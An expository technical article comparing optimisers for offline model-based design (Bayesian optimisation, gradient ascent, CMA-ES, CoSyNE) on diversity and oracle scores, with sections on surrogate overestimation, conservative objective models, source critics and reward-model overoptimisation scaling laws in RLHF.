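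A high b, the best score so far, can also make expected improvement too small to guide the search. *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) argues that this makes the method fail on many problems, and adds a second source of guidance based on the slope of the function. In the two-peak example, once the search has found the score of 1, a design with a predicted score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 10⁻¹¹. Expected improvement therefore does not direct the search towards more good designs on the true peak.

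### Clustering on the Branin function

Yao and colleagues show an example of Bayesian optimisation returning a narrow batch on the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem with three equally good global optima. In their paper's introductory figure, the designs from Bayesian optimisation with qUCB cluster around only one of the three.

This is consistent with how qUCB works. The batch formula keeps designs apart while their scores are uncertain, but it does not require a design at every optimum. Once the search has found one optimum, another with the same score offers no improvement. The figure shows only the proposed designs, so the search may never have explored the other two optima closely, or it may have found them and dropped them in the final selection because their best designs scored very slightly lower.

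The figure shows that Bayesian optimisation does not always cover several modes, even on a two-dimensional function whose peaks are equally high. One example is not enough to tell how often such clustering happens.

In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a search stops only after three runs of ten failed batches, so it tries at least about 2,000 designs. At most 6 or 7% of these can be selected for the final 128. The final batch is varied only if the high-scoring queries are spread out.

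### A Gaussian process fitted to a surrogate

In offline search, as in the version of Bayesian optimisation that Trabucco and colleagues tested, σ measures uncertainty about the surrogate's scores, not the oracle's. After a query at x = 2 in the two-peak example, the Gaussian process correctly predicts the surrogate's score of 1 there, with a standard deviation of 0, but the oracle's score is 0.0002. More queries nearby would make the Gaussian process more accurate about the false peak without providing any evidence that the peak is false.

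In an online search, the oracle would return 0.0002 for the same first query, so there would be no reason to stay near x = 2. With ℓ = 1 and κ = 2, the next query would be about 4.3 length-scales away, at x ≈ −2.3, which happens to be on the true peak. The offline search moves only 1.27 length-scales because the surrogate gives high values in the region around x = 2.

Trabucco and colleagues argue that this makes online methods unsuitable for offline problems without changes. They call such methods optimistic because they query completely unseen designs, whether or not those designs are good, and rely on the oracle's answers to correct their mistakes. Optimism is no longer desirable without access to the oracle, because a search of the learned model tends to find designs that the model wrongly scores highly, much as adversarial examples cause an image classifier to give wrong labels. Trabucco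 and colleagues also reject the simplest remedy, staying very close to the data, because finding a better design usually means moving at least somewhat away from it.

The argument applies most directly when the uncertainty bonus helps choose the designs that the laboratory will test. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the bonus only decides where to query the surrogate, and the final selection ranks designs by the surrogate's score. A query at a bad design therefore wastes only a little computing time, unless the surrogate overrates the design and the final selection keeps it.

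The Gaussian process also does not show when the search has left the surrogate's training data. If the dataset behind the two-peak surrogate had no designs above x = 0, the surrogate's scores there would be guesses, but the Gaussian process would treat them the same as its scores on the left. If a Gaussian process were instead fitted directly to the dataset, its uncertainty would grow with distance from the tested designs, and an offline search could subtract κσ instead of adding it. In the one-step example, this would make the tried design the most attractive one, so the same memory that pushes an online search outwards would keep an offline search close to its data.

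## Measured differences between the optimisers

Yao and colleagues ran six optimisers on six design tasks. Bayesian optimisation returned a varied final set on every task. Gradient ascent and Adam returned narrow sets, but so did CoSyNE, one of the two evolutionary algorithms. The other, CMA-ES, returned varied sets on some tasks and fairly narrow ones on others. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the optimisers without the paper's own method for raising diversity.

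### Tasks and set-up

Three of the tasks are TF Bind 8, Superconductor and D'Kitty. The UTR task is to find a DNA sequence that leads to high gene expression. The ChEMBL task is to find a molecule that scores highly in a particular blood test, and its dataset has only 1,093 molecules. The Molecule task is to find a molecule that repels water as strongly as possible.

Every optimiser had the same Sobol starting points, batches of 64, restart rules and final selection of 128 designs. An optimiser that keeps improving runs for longer under these rules, so the six may have made different numbers of queries. Yao and colleagues repeated each search with ten random seeds. Bayesian optimisation appears twice, once with batch expected improvement (qEI) and once with the batch upper confidence bound (qUCB).

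### Pairwise diversity

The table gives the average pairwise diversity of the final sets, with the dataset's own diversity for comparison.

| | TF Bind 8 | UTR | ChEMBL | Molecule | Superconductor | D'Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 65.9 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adam | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 66.2 | 12.8 | 164 |
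| CoSyNE | 5.6 | 12.7 | 28.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qEI) | 73.7 | 73.8 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 190 | 124 |

An optimiser can produce narrow sets of designs even without using gradients. CoSyNE, which uses none, produced sets about as narrow as those of gradient ascent. Its designs were less varied than gradient ascent's on TF Bind 8 and Molecule, more varied on UTR and ChEMBL, and had a diversity of 0.0 on both continuous tasks. CMA-ES produced more varied designs than CoSyNE on all six tasks.

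For the four discrete tasks, the figures are percentages of the largest possible edit distance. A value of 73.7 on TF Bind 8 means that turning one sequence into another takes changes to about 74% of its letters on average. This is close to the upper limit of 75.6% for a set of 128 eight-letter sequences. The limit is 75.6% because that is the share of pairs that differ at a position when the four letters appear there equally often, and no other mix of letters gives a higher share.

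The figures for the two continuous tasks are on some other scale. The search space for Superconductor runs from −4 to 4 in each of 86 dimensions, so two designs can be at most 8√86 ≈ 74 apart. The 190 for Bayesian optimisation therefore cannot be a straight-line distance in that space. The figures can be compared only within a column.

Averages across tasks are hard to interpret because one task can dominate them. Yao and colleagues subtract the dataset's average diversity from each optimiser's, which gives CMA-ES a lead of 9.5. That lead depends on D'Kitty, where CMA-ES scored 164. Without that task, its average would be 4.3 below the dataset's. The larger differences were consistent across tasks. Bayesian optimisation with qEI was more varied than the dataset on all six, while gradient ascent, Adam and CoSyNE were less varied on all six. Bayesian optimisation's average lead was 47.1 with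 qEI and 43.5 with qUCB.

### Coverage and novelty

L1 coverage, the average range along each dimension, gives much the same ranking.

| | TF Bind 8 | UTR | ChEMBL | Molecule | Superconductor | D'Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.42 | 0.31 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 6.26 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adam | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
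| CMA-ES | 0.33 | 0.48 | 2.18 | 1.82 | 3.26 | 3.77 |
| CoSyNE | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qEI) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 2.37 | 2.11 | 7.84 | 6.61 |

For the discrete tasks, Yao and colleagues first turned each design into a list of numbers with a pretrained model (DNABERT-2 for the DNA sequences), so the values in those columns are not on the scale of the search space.

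CoSyNE's coverage of 0.10 shows that its final sets on the continuous tasks were not single points, even though their pairwise diversity rounds to zero. A set of nearly identical designs with one or two outliers would give both numbers. On Superconductor, CMA-ES's coverage was 41% of the width of the search space, but its pairwise diversity was only a fifth of the dataset's. This suggests one large cluster and a few distant designs.

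Bayesian optimisation's coverage on Superconductor is 7.84, almost what random sampling would give. The expected range of 128 designs drawn uniformly from an interval of width 8 is 8 × 127/129 = 7.88. The search was not necessarily random, because designs piled up at both edges would have a similar range. But Papenmeier and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation can behave like random search on high-dimensional problems, and the baseline tables contain no random search for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the variety came from the acquisition function.

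On D'Kitty, the dataset spans 0.58 per dimension, while the search space spans 8. The final sets from Bayesian optimisation spanned 11 times the dataset's range, and those from CMA-ES spanned more than six times that range. Much of their variety was therefore outside the range of the robots in the dataset.

Gradient ascent moved about as far from the known designs as the other optimisers did, but its final designs were closer to one another. Minimum novelty, the average distance from a final design to its nearest neighbour in the dataset, averaged 74.5 across the tasks for gradient ascent, 72.3 for CMA-ES and 76.2 for Bayesian optimisation with qEI.

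### Best and typical designs

The next table gives the best and median oracle scores in each final set. A score of 100 matches the best design in the full dataset, which includes designs withheld from the optimisers. The first row covers the designs they were given.

| | TF Bind 8 | UTR | ChEMBL | Molecule | Superconductor | D'Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 43.9 / 33.7 | 59.4 / 42.8 | 60.5 / 50.9 | 88.9 / 87.6 | 40.0 / 6.7 | 88.4 / 77.8 |
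| Gradient ascent | 90.0 / 58.1 | 80.9 / 58.6 | 60.2 / 59.3 | 88.8 / 85.3 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 65.6 / 65.1 |
| Adam | 62.9 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 60.4 | 62.9 / 59.2 | 92.3 / 87.9 | 37.8 / 37.4 | 58.4 / 56.8 |
| CMA-ES | 87.6 / 50.7 | 86.2 / 71.7 | 66.1 / 63.3 | 106 / 83.9 | 49.0 / 37.9 | 72.2 / 59.3 |
| CoSyNE | 61.7 / 55.3 | 57.3 / 53.6 | 63.6 / 60.8 | 94.8 / 87.4 | 37.0 / 36.6 | 62.7 / 59.3 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qEI) | 87.3 / 48.5 | 86.2 / 59.9 | 65.4 / 63.3 | 116 / 86.7 | 53.1 / 28.7 | 84.4 / 72.4 |

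The optimisers differed far more in their best designs than in their typical ones. Averaged over the tasks, the best design from Bayesian optimisation beat the best known design by 19.4 points with qUCB and 18.7 with qEI. The lead was 14.4 for CMA-ES, 6.8 for gradient ascent and 0.5 for Adam, while CoSyNE fell 0.6 short. The median design from each of the six optimisers scored between 8.9 and 11.5 points above the dataset.

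A varied set of designs gives the laboratory many chances of finding an excellent one, while a set of near-duplicates gives it roughly one chance. On Superconductor, gradient ascent's best and median scores were both 36.0, while Bayesian optimisation with qEI had a best score of 53.1 and a median of 28.7. A laboratory that could test only one design, picked at random from the set, would typically have done better with gradient ascent, but one that could test all 128 would have done much better with Bayesian optimisation.

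More variety did not always mean better designs. CMA-ES had the most varied set on D'Kitty, but its best robot scored 72.2, below the median robot in the dataset. Gradient ascent scored lower still. Bayesian optimisation reached 84.4, but none of the five searches in the table matched the best robot in the dataset, which scored 88.4.

The high diversity on ChEMBL may also mean little. The molecules from Bayesian optimisation with qEI, written as strings of symbols, had an average edit distance of 99.3%, but their median oracle score was 63.3 with no measurable variation across seeds. CMA-ES and qUCB had the same median. The oracle is a random forest, which gives the same score to all designs that follow the same branches through its trees. Perhaps most of these strings are too unusual for the forest to distinguish, or do not describe valid molecules.

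### Where gradient ascent did well

On TF Bind 8, gradient ascent had the highest median in the table and the highest best score. The best scores are effectively tied, at 90.0 ± 4.3 for gradient ascent, 87.6 ± 8.3 for CMA-ES and 87.3 ± 5.8 for Bayesian optimisation with qEI (95% confidence intervals). The lead in the median is clearer, at 58.1 compared with 48.5 for qEI.

Yao and colleagues' results for RoMA, a method that favours designs around which the surrogate's score changes smoothly, give a reason to doubt the 90.0. One version of RoMA used the same surrogate as the plain runs. With gradient ascent, its best scores were practically the same as those of plain gradient ascent on four of the six tasks, but its best score was 62.0 instead of 90.0 on TF Bind 8 and 60.9 instead of 80.9 on UTR.

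The sets barely differed otherwise. On UTR, both had a median of 58.6 and almost the same pairwise diversity. The smoothness term could have affected only these two best scores, or one of the rows could contain an error. If the lower scores are the correct ones for plain gradient ascent, it did not have the highest best score on any task.

### Variation between seeds

Gradient methods were also less reliable. On D'Kitty, the best score was 65.6 ± 14.5 for gradient ascent and 84.4 ± 0.9 for Bayesian optimisation with qEI. Averaged over the six tasks, the interval for the best score was about ±8 for gradient ascent and ±10 for Adam, but only ±3 for CMA-ES and ±2 for Bayesian optimisation with qEI.

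One would expect this from narrow final sets. If all 128 designs are nearly the same, the result depends on a single peak, which may be good or bad. A varied set averages out some of that luck. Consistent scores can still be poor, though. CMA-ES scored 72.2 ± 0.1 on D'Kitty, consistently worse than the dataset's median robot.

Adam's average diversity on Superconductor, 6.4 ± 14.5, does not describe any actual run. About nine seeds must have had a diversity near 0 and one a diversity near 64, almost as high as the dataset's 66.0. This follows because diversity cannot be negative, and for ten non-negative numbers, the half-width of a standard 95% interval (based on the t-distribution) is at most 2.26 times the mean. It reaches that limit only if nine of them are zero. Adam's ratio is 14.5/6.4 ≈ 2.27, within rounding error of the limit. Adam's result on D'Kitty, 6.2 ± 14.0, has the same pattern.

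Adam thus returned either a single clump or a set about as varied as the data, depending on something that differed between seeds, such as the starting points.

### Does local search explain the differences?

Yao and colleagues attribute the narrow sets to local search along gradients, but this explanation does not cover CoSyNE. The paper's other experiments allow a further test because they combine the same six optimisers with different surrogates and search objectives.

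The next table covers seven of these objectives: the plain surrogate, two versions each of RoMA and of conservative objective models (COMs), and one version each of ROMO and GAMBO. It leaves out the paper's own method, which rewards diversity directly and raised it for every optimiser. Each figure is the average pairwise diversity minus the dataset's average.

| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
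|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −53.5 | −6.9 |
| Adam | −52.4 | −12.3 |
| CMA-ES | −38.2 | 16.8 |
| CoSyNE | −53.6 | −40.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qEI) | 30.0 | 51.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qUCB) | 30.3 | 51.3 |

Bayesian optimisation produced the most varied sets whatever the objective, and CoSyNE always produced narrow ones. The diversity of the sets from gradient ascent, Adam and CMA-ES depended heavily on the objective.

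COMs even reversed the order of gradient ascent and CMA-ES. This method trains the surrogate to give lower scores to designs that gradient ascent would wrongly find promising. With the specially trained surrogate, gradient ascent was more varied than CMA-ES on five of the six tasks:

| | TF Bind 8 | UTR | ChEMBL | Molecule | Superconductor | D'Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with COMs | 66.6 | 57.4 | 81.6 | 3.8 | 99.5 | 21.1 |
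| CMA-ES with COMs | 24.8 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent is equally local on the plain surrogate and with COMs, so locality alone cannot explain why its sets of designs were narrow on the plain surrogate. A local optimiser's runs stay apart if the surrogate has a separate peak near each start, but come together if it slopes towards one place. Pessimism, meaning low predicted scores for unfamiliar designs, could create such nearby peaks. The novelty figures fit this explanation, since gradient ascent's designs on TF Bind 8 and ChEMBL were only about half as far from the dataset with COMs as on the plain surrogate. However, this version of COMs also updates the surrogate using the procedure from the COMs paper, so the differences may not be due to pessimism alone.

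The best score from gradient ascent on D'Kitty also rose, from 65.6 to 91.8, which is higher than the scores of the best known robot and plain Bayesian optimisation. On this task, improving the surrogate helped more than changing the optimiser.

The stopping rule may explain part of the difference between CMA-ES and CoSyNE. With Hansen's default constants and 64 samples per generation, CMA-ES needs at least 70 generations to make its sampling distribution 100 times narrower in the 256-dimensional latent space, and at least 24 in D'Kitty's 56 dimensions. The search restarts after only ten failed batches, and many CMA-ES searches could therefore have restarted while their distributions were still wide. CoSyNE has no such limit on how fast its population can lose variety. If this is right, a longer search would narrow the final sets from CMA-ES, which were already fairly narrow on Superconductor.

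### Why diversity reached exactly zero

On Superconductor and D'Kitty, gradient ascent had a diversity of 0.0 in all ten seeds. L1 coverage was also 0.00, so the final designs differed by less than 0.005 per dimension on average, in a search space 8 units wide in each dimension. The 64 starting points on Superconductor were typically about 30 units apart.

These figures fit both earlier explanations, that all the runs ended in the same narrow region or that the final selection kept only near-duplicates from a single run.

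The restart rule makes a final set of near-duplicates plausible. A batch that only ties the best score so far does not count as a failure, and a run that has stopped moving produces a tie at every step. Taken literally, the rule would never end such a search, so copies of the same design would accumulate until some other limit stopped it, as one must have.

One of the ten Adam seeds produced a varied set, which fits both explanations. In that seed, the runs may have split between two corners, or two separate runs may have had nearly equal predicted scores. Comparing the endpoints of all 64 runs before the final selection would show which explanation is right, and whether gradient ascent needs a different way of searching or only of choosing the final designs.

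### Design-Bench and later comparisons

Gradient ascent did better in the original *Design-Bench* comparison of 2022, leading on some tasks. One possible reason is that Trabucco and colleagues started it from the best known designs. On D'Kitty, these designs occupy a tiny part of the search space, so a run that starts among them is much more likely to stay where the surrogate is accurate. The better results may therefore be due as much to the starting points as to the optimiser.

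Two of the 2022 tasks have since turned out to be faulty. The goal in Ant is to design the body of a four-legged robot that runs fast, and the goal in Hopper is to choose the weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. Yao and colleagues left out Ant because of problems reproducing its results and Hopper because of errors in its original code. The errors in Hopper also weaken the earlier finding that gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse without rescaled inputs and scores, because that finding comes from Hopper. They left out two more tasks, one because it required training a neural network to score each design and the other because it closely resembled TF Bind 8.

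A newer comparison by Qian and colleagues covers 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks. Their own method had the best average rank, 3.1, so even the top method usually did not win an individual task. It learns from artificial search paths that lead from worse designs to better ones, and it clusters its candidates to keep the final set diverse. The 25 methods differ in their models as well as in how they search, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

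Two robot design studies from 2026 each compared optimisers on the same problem. Gradient-based optimisers did well on Bohlinger and Peters' robots, which had hundreds of parameters, and badly on the four-parameter robot in Yao and colleagues' *SurGE*. One likely reason is the number of parameters. Another is that Bohlinger and Peters penalised designs for straying from a reference body, while the plain gradient runs in *SurGE* had no such penalty.

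## What the search pattern means for errors in the model

Even if a surrogate's errors average zero, its prediction for the design that a search selects will usually be too high. A prediction can be high because the design is good or because the error is large and positive, and picking the highest prediction favours both.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose the predicted score P is the true score T plus an independent error E, both are normally distributed, and the error has mean zero. If m is the average true score, a design with predicted score p has an expected true score of

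E[T | P = p] = m + (p − m) · Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(E)).

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5, the fraction is 0.8, so a design predicted to score 3 above average should score 2.4 above average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is 0.1, and a design with the same prediction should score only 0.3 above average.

The model's errors tend to be larger far from the training data. Suppose a search considers 500 designs near the data and 500 far from it, and the true scores in each group have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

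| | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.5 | 3 |
| Highest predicted score, on average | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| True score of that design, on average | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The search would almost always choose a design far from the data, even though the design the model rates highest near the data is nearly three times as good.

When all errors have the same spread, a higher prediction still means a better design on average. When two groups of designs have errors with different spreads, the relationship can reverse. Designs with a predicted score of 2 have an average true score of 0.78, but those with a predicted score of 4 average 0.43, because nearly all of them are far from the data. Searching harder can therefore make the result worse. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues saw this with plain gradient ascent in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective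 Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). It reached good oracle scores when they chose the number of steps by hand, but the scores soon fell if it ran longer.

### Which errors each optimiser finds

Gradient ascent finds errors near its path, even very narrow ones. Small errors in the slope can add up across many dimensions. Suppose the surrogate's slope is wrong by 0.01 in each of 256 dimensions. A random step of length 1 changes the prediction error by about 0.01, because the contributions mostly cancel, but a step of the same length in the direction of the slope errors raises it by 0.01 × √256 = 0.16. Gradient ascent moves partly in that direction, because the surrogate's slope is the true slope plus the slope errors.

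An evolution strategy with a large step size averages the surrogate over a wide region, so narrow errors have little effect on the mean of its search distribution, but broad errors still shift it. In the extreme case where the surrogate keeps rising outside the data, the mean moves towards the edge of the search space whatever the step size, because averaging does not change a constant slope. Narrow errors can also still affect the final selection, which keeps any samples that land on a narrow false peak.

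Bayesian optimisation can find errors far from its starting designs, because its uncertainty bonus directs queries to untried regions. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely example from LogP, a task where the aim is to find a molecule that repels water, with a penalty for ring structures. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset had a carbon ring, and 2.7% had two or more. The surrogate's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over the whole dataset, 16.5 for molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with at least two. The top molecule from plain Bayesian optimisation had two rings, which lowered its true score.

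This result comes from one molecule, and the explanation is a hypothesis. A wide-ranging search does not always end further from the data. In the 2025 comparison of six optimisers, Bayesian optimisation's final designs were hardly further from the dataset than gradient ascent's.

### The two-peak example with the oracle

In the two-peak example, the broad peak is real, so the 20 designs kept from gradient ascent score only 0.0002 on the oracle, while the mean of the evolution strategy with σ = 2 scores 0.68.

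Suppose instead the narrow peak is real and the broad one is the error. The surrogate is unchanged, so both optimisers return the same designs as before, but the design that was better is now the worse one.

| Designs tested | Best oracle score if the broad peak is real | Best oracle score if the narrow peak is real |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from gradient ascent, all at x = 2 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the evolution strategy with σ = 2 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
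| One design at the top of each peak | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Smoothing helps only if false peaks are narrower than true ones. The surrogate's scores don't show whether they are, but a batch with one design on each peak does well either way.

Real peaks can be narrow. Kim and colleagues point out that changing a single amino acid can abruptly change a protein's properties. Trabucco and colleagues (2021) similarly object that training surrogates to be smooth may not work if the true function is not smooth.

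### Correlated failure

If 128 designs are nearly identical, they depend on the same prediction, so testing them all amounts to one test of the surrogate. If the prediction is wrong, they all fail.

Suppose each of the 128 designs succeeds with probability p. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is p. If they are independent, it is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸. If they form ten clumps that each succeed or fail as a unit, the chance falls in between.

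| Chance that one design succeeds | One clump | Ten independent clumps | 128 independent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.9% |

Variety makes it less likely that every design fails, but it does not improve the average design, because the expected number of successes is the same in each row.

Spreading out can also lower each design's chance of success, if it means testing less promising designs. A single clump with a 50% chance of success is as likely to produce at least one success as 128 independent designs that each have a 0.54% chance. Varied designs are not necessarily independent, because a surrogate that overrates every unusual molecule can be wrong about 128 very different ones.

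Yao and colleagues (2024) report the oracle score for the single top-ranked design and for the best of the top 128. Each search made 2,048 surrogate queries. The table gives averages over ten seeds for four of the eight tasks, including GFP, where the aim is to make a protein of 237 amino acids fluoresce more brightly.

| | LogP | TF Bind 8 | ChEMBL | GFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known design | 11.3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 3.53 |
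| Gradient ascent, 1 design | −5.4 | 0.43 | −1.95 | 3.18 |
| Gradient ascent, best of 128 | −5.1 | 0.98 | −1.95 | 3.49 |
| Bayesian optimisation, 1 design | −52.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| Bayesian optimisation, best of 128 | 135.3 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 2.26 |

On LogP, testing 128 molecules instead of one barely improved gradient ascent's result, as we would expect if its candidates tended to fail together. Bayesian optimisation's top-ranked molecule was much worse, but its best of 128 was far better than any known molecule. On ChEMBL, gradient ascent scored −1.95 in every seed, whether one molecule was tested or 128. CMA-ES and two other optimisers had exactly the same result, so −1.95 may be a default score for invalid molecules.

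The other two tasks do not fit this pattern. On TF Bind 8, the extra tests more than doubled gradient ascent's score. Its designs may differ by only about one letter, but one letter can matter in a sequence of eight. On GFP, even the best of 128 designs from Bayesian optimisation scored far below the best known protein.

### Conservative objective models

Conservative objective models (COMs) change the surrogate instead of the optimiser. In their 2021 paper, Trabucco and colleagues repeatedly take designs from the dataset during training and move each one 50 gradient steps uphill on the current surrogate. They then train the surrogate to minimise

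½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_ascent[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)]).

The first term is the usual squared error. The second lowers predictions at the ends of the 50-step climbs and raises them on the dataset, so that the surrogate does not underestimate values everywhere. The weight α adjusts automatically to keep the gap between the two average predictions below a chosen limit.

The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has made the surrogate pessimistic. Under several assumptions, Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the average prediction at the ends of the climbs is no higher than the average true score there. Predictions for individual designs can still be too high.

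COMs had an average best-of-128 score of 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates, scored 0.852. But these averages depend heavily on Hopper, the task whose code later turned out to contain errors. COMs scored roughly 2.06 on Hopper, about 1.3 times as high as the next best method. Without Hopper, the averages are about 0.81 for COMs, 0.73 for the averaged surrogates and 0.70 for plain gradient ascent. CbAS, an older method that uses a generative model to stay near the data, reaches 0.79.

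Pessimism can raise or lower the median score, depending on the task. On D'Kitty, the median was 0.885 with COMs and 0.509 with plain gradient ascent. COMs had the lower median on TF Bind 8 (0.497 compared with 0.609) and Superconductor (0.386 compared with 0.476). Where an ordinary surrogate already guides the search well, pessimism can keep it from reaching better designs.

The penalty acts directly only on places that gradient ascent can reach from the data. Suppose the dataset behind the two-peak surrogate has no designs above x = 0. Gradient ascent from the data then always leads to the true peak, so training never directly lowers the false one. This does not affect a gradient search that starts from the data, but Bayesian optimisation could still find the false peak.

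### Source critics

A source critic is a second neural network that learns to tell the dataset's designs from the search's proposals. The 2024 method of Yao and colleagues trains it to score the dataset's designs as far above the proposals as possible, while limiting how quickly its score can change as the design changes. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the proposals would have to move to match the dataset.

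The search then maximises

f(z) − λ (E_data[c(z′)] − c(z)),

where f is the surrogate and c is the critic. The penalty is positive when a design looks less typical of the dataset than the average known design does. Yao and colleagues retrain the critic during the search and choose λ automatically from 200 possible settings. Unlike the penalty in COMs, this one applies wherever the optimiser proposes a design, so it also suits Bayesian optimisation.

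They compared 16 methods on eight tasks. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| | Testing 1 design | Testing 128 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent with critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation with critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| COMs | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Bayesian optimisation with the critic ranked best with both one test and 128 tests. COMs ranked second with one test but fell behind plain Bayesian optimisation with 128. This fits the idea that extra tests help less when designs tend to fail together, and that avoiding errors matters most when only one design is tested.

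The individual results on LogP are more mixed. With one test, the critic raised Bayesian optimisation's score from −52.5 to 21.3, though with a standard deviation of 33.2 across seeds. With 128 tests, it lowered the score from 135.3 to 122.1. The critic also lowered the score of gradient ascent's single design from −5.4 to −68.6.

A critic cannot detect errors among designs that resemble the data. If the dataset behind the two-peak surrogate covered the whole interval except the region just around x = 2, a design at the false peak could look typical and receive no penalty. If the dataset stopped at x = 0, the critic could penalise that design, but it would penalise a real peak there just as much.

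### What can be learned from offline data

Small errors can build up even if the surrogate meets the condition that Qian and colleagues propose, accuracy at the designs the optimiser visits. Suppose a greedy algorithm chooses k items one at a time, and each new item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. If every prediction along the way is within a fraction β of the true value, and r = (1 − β)/(1 + β), Qian and colleagues prove that the result is at least this share of the best possible value:

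(r/k) / (1 − r(1 − 1/k)) · (1 − rᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ).

| Largest error along the path | Guarantee for 10 items | Guarantee for 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

These are worst cases, and actual results may be much better. But the guarantee for a long search is weak even when every prediction is within 5% of the truth.

Good average accuracy can also be insufficient for minimising convex functions, as it was for maximum coverage, even though convex functions have no false valleys to trap a search. Qian and colleagues describe a proof by Balkanski and Singer that, for some learnable families of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum from a reasonable number of examples. An algorithm can learn the function's value almost everywhere from these examples,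 but not the hidden structure that determines where the minimum is.

Accuracy along the search path is hard to check because the true scores there are unknown until someone tests the designs. The condition still suggests concentrating training on likely search paths. When Qian and colleagues trained three existing methods on their artificial search paths, the results improved in almost all cases.

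### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The reward model is the surrogate, a response is a design and human judgement is the oracle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise requires reward models to be accurate where the search goes. It describes averaging several reward models as one remedy, because the average is less sensitive to the errors of any one model.

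#### The 2022 scaling laws

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and validated proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the gold score.

They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like final selection with k = 1. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence K between the original and optimised distributions of responses. For best-of-n, this is

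K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d = √K, the gold score, measured relative to the original model, closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd),
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score under best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or n ≈ 147. Larger values of n would keep raising the proxy score while lowering the true one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held at n = 60,000.

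Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to start lowering it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning's gold score was further below its proxy score at first but reached a higher peak.

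Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given KL divergence, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

#### The 2026 re-examination

The 2022 laws do not give a formula for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

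√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K limits the gain because a policy cannot strongly favour good responses without moving away from the original distribution. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contains no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant response in the data.

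The limit rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with ln(pM), so ten times as much data justifies an increase of about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, that means making n about ten times as large. Setting the budget itself requires knowing p, which is a simplification of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

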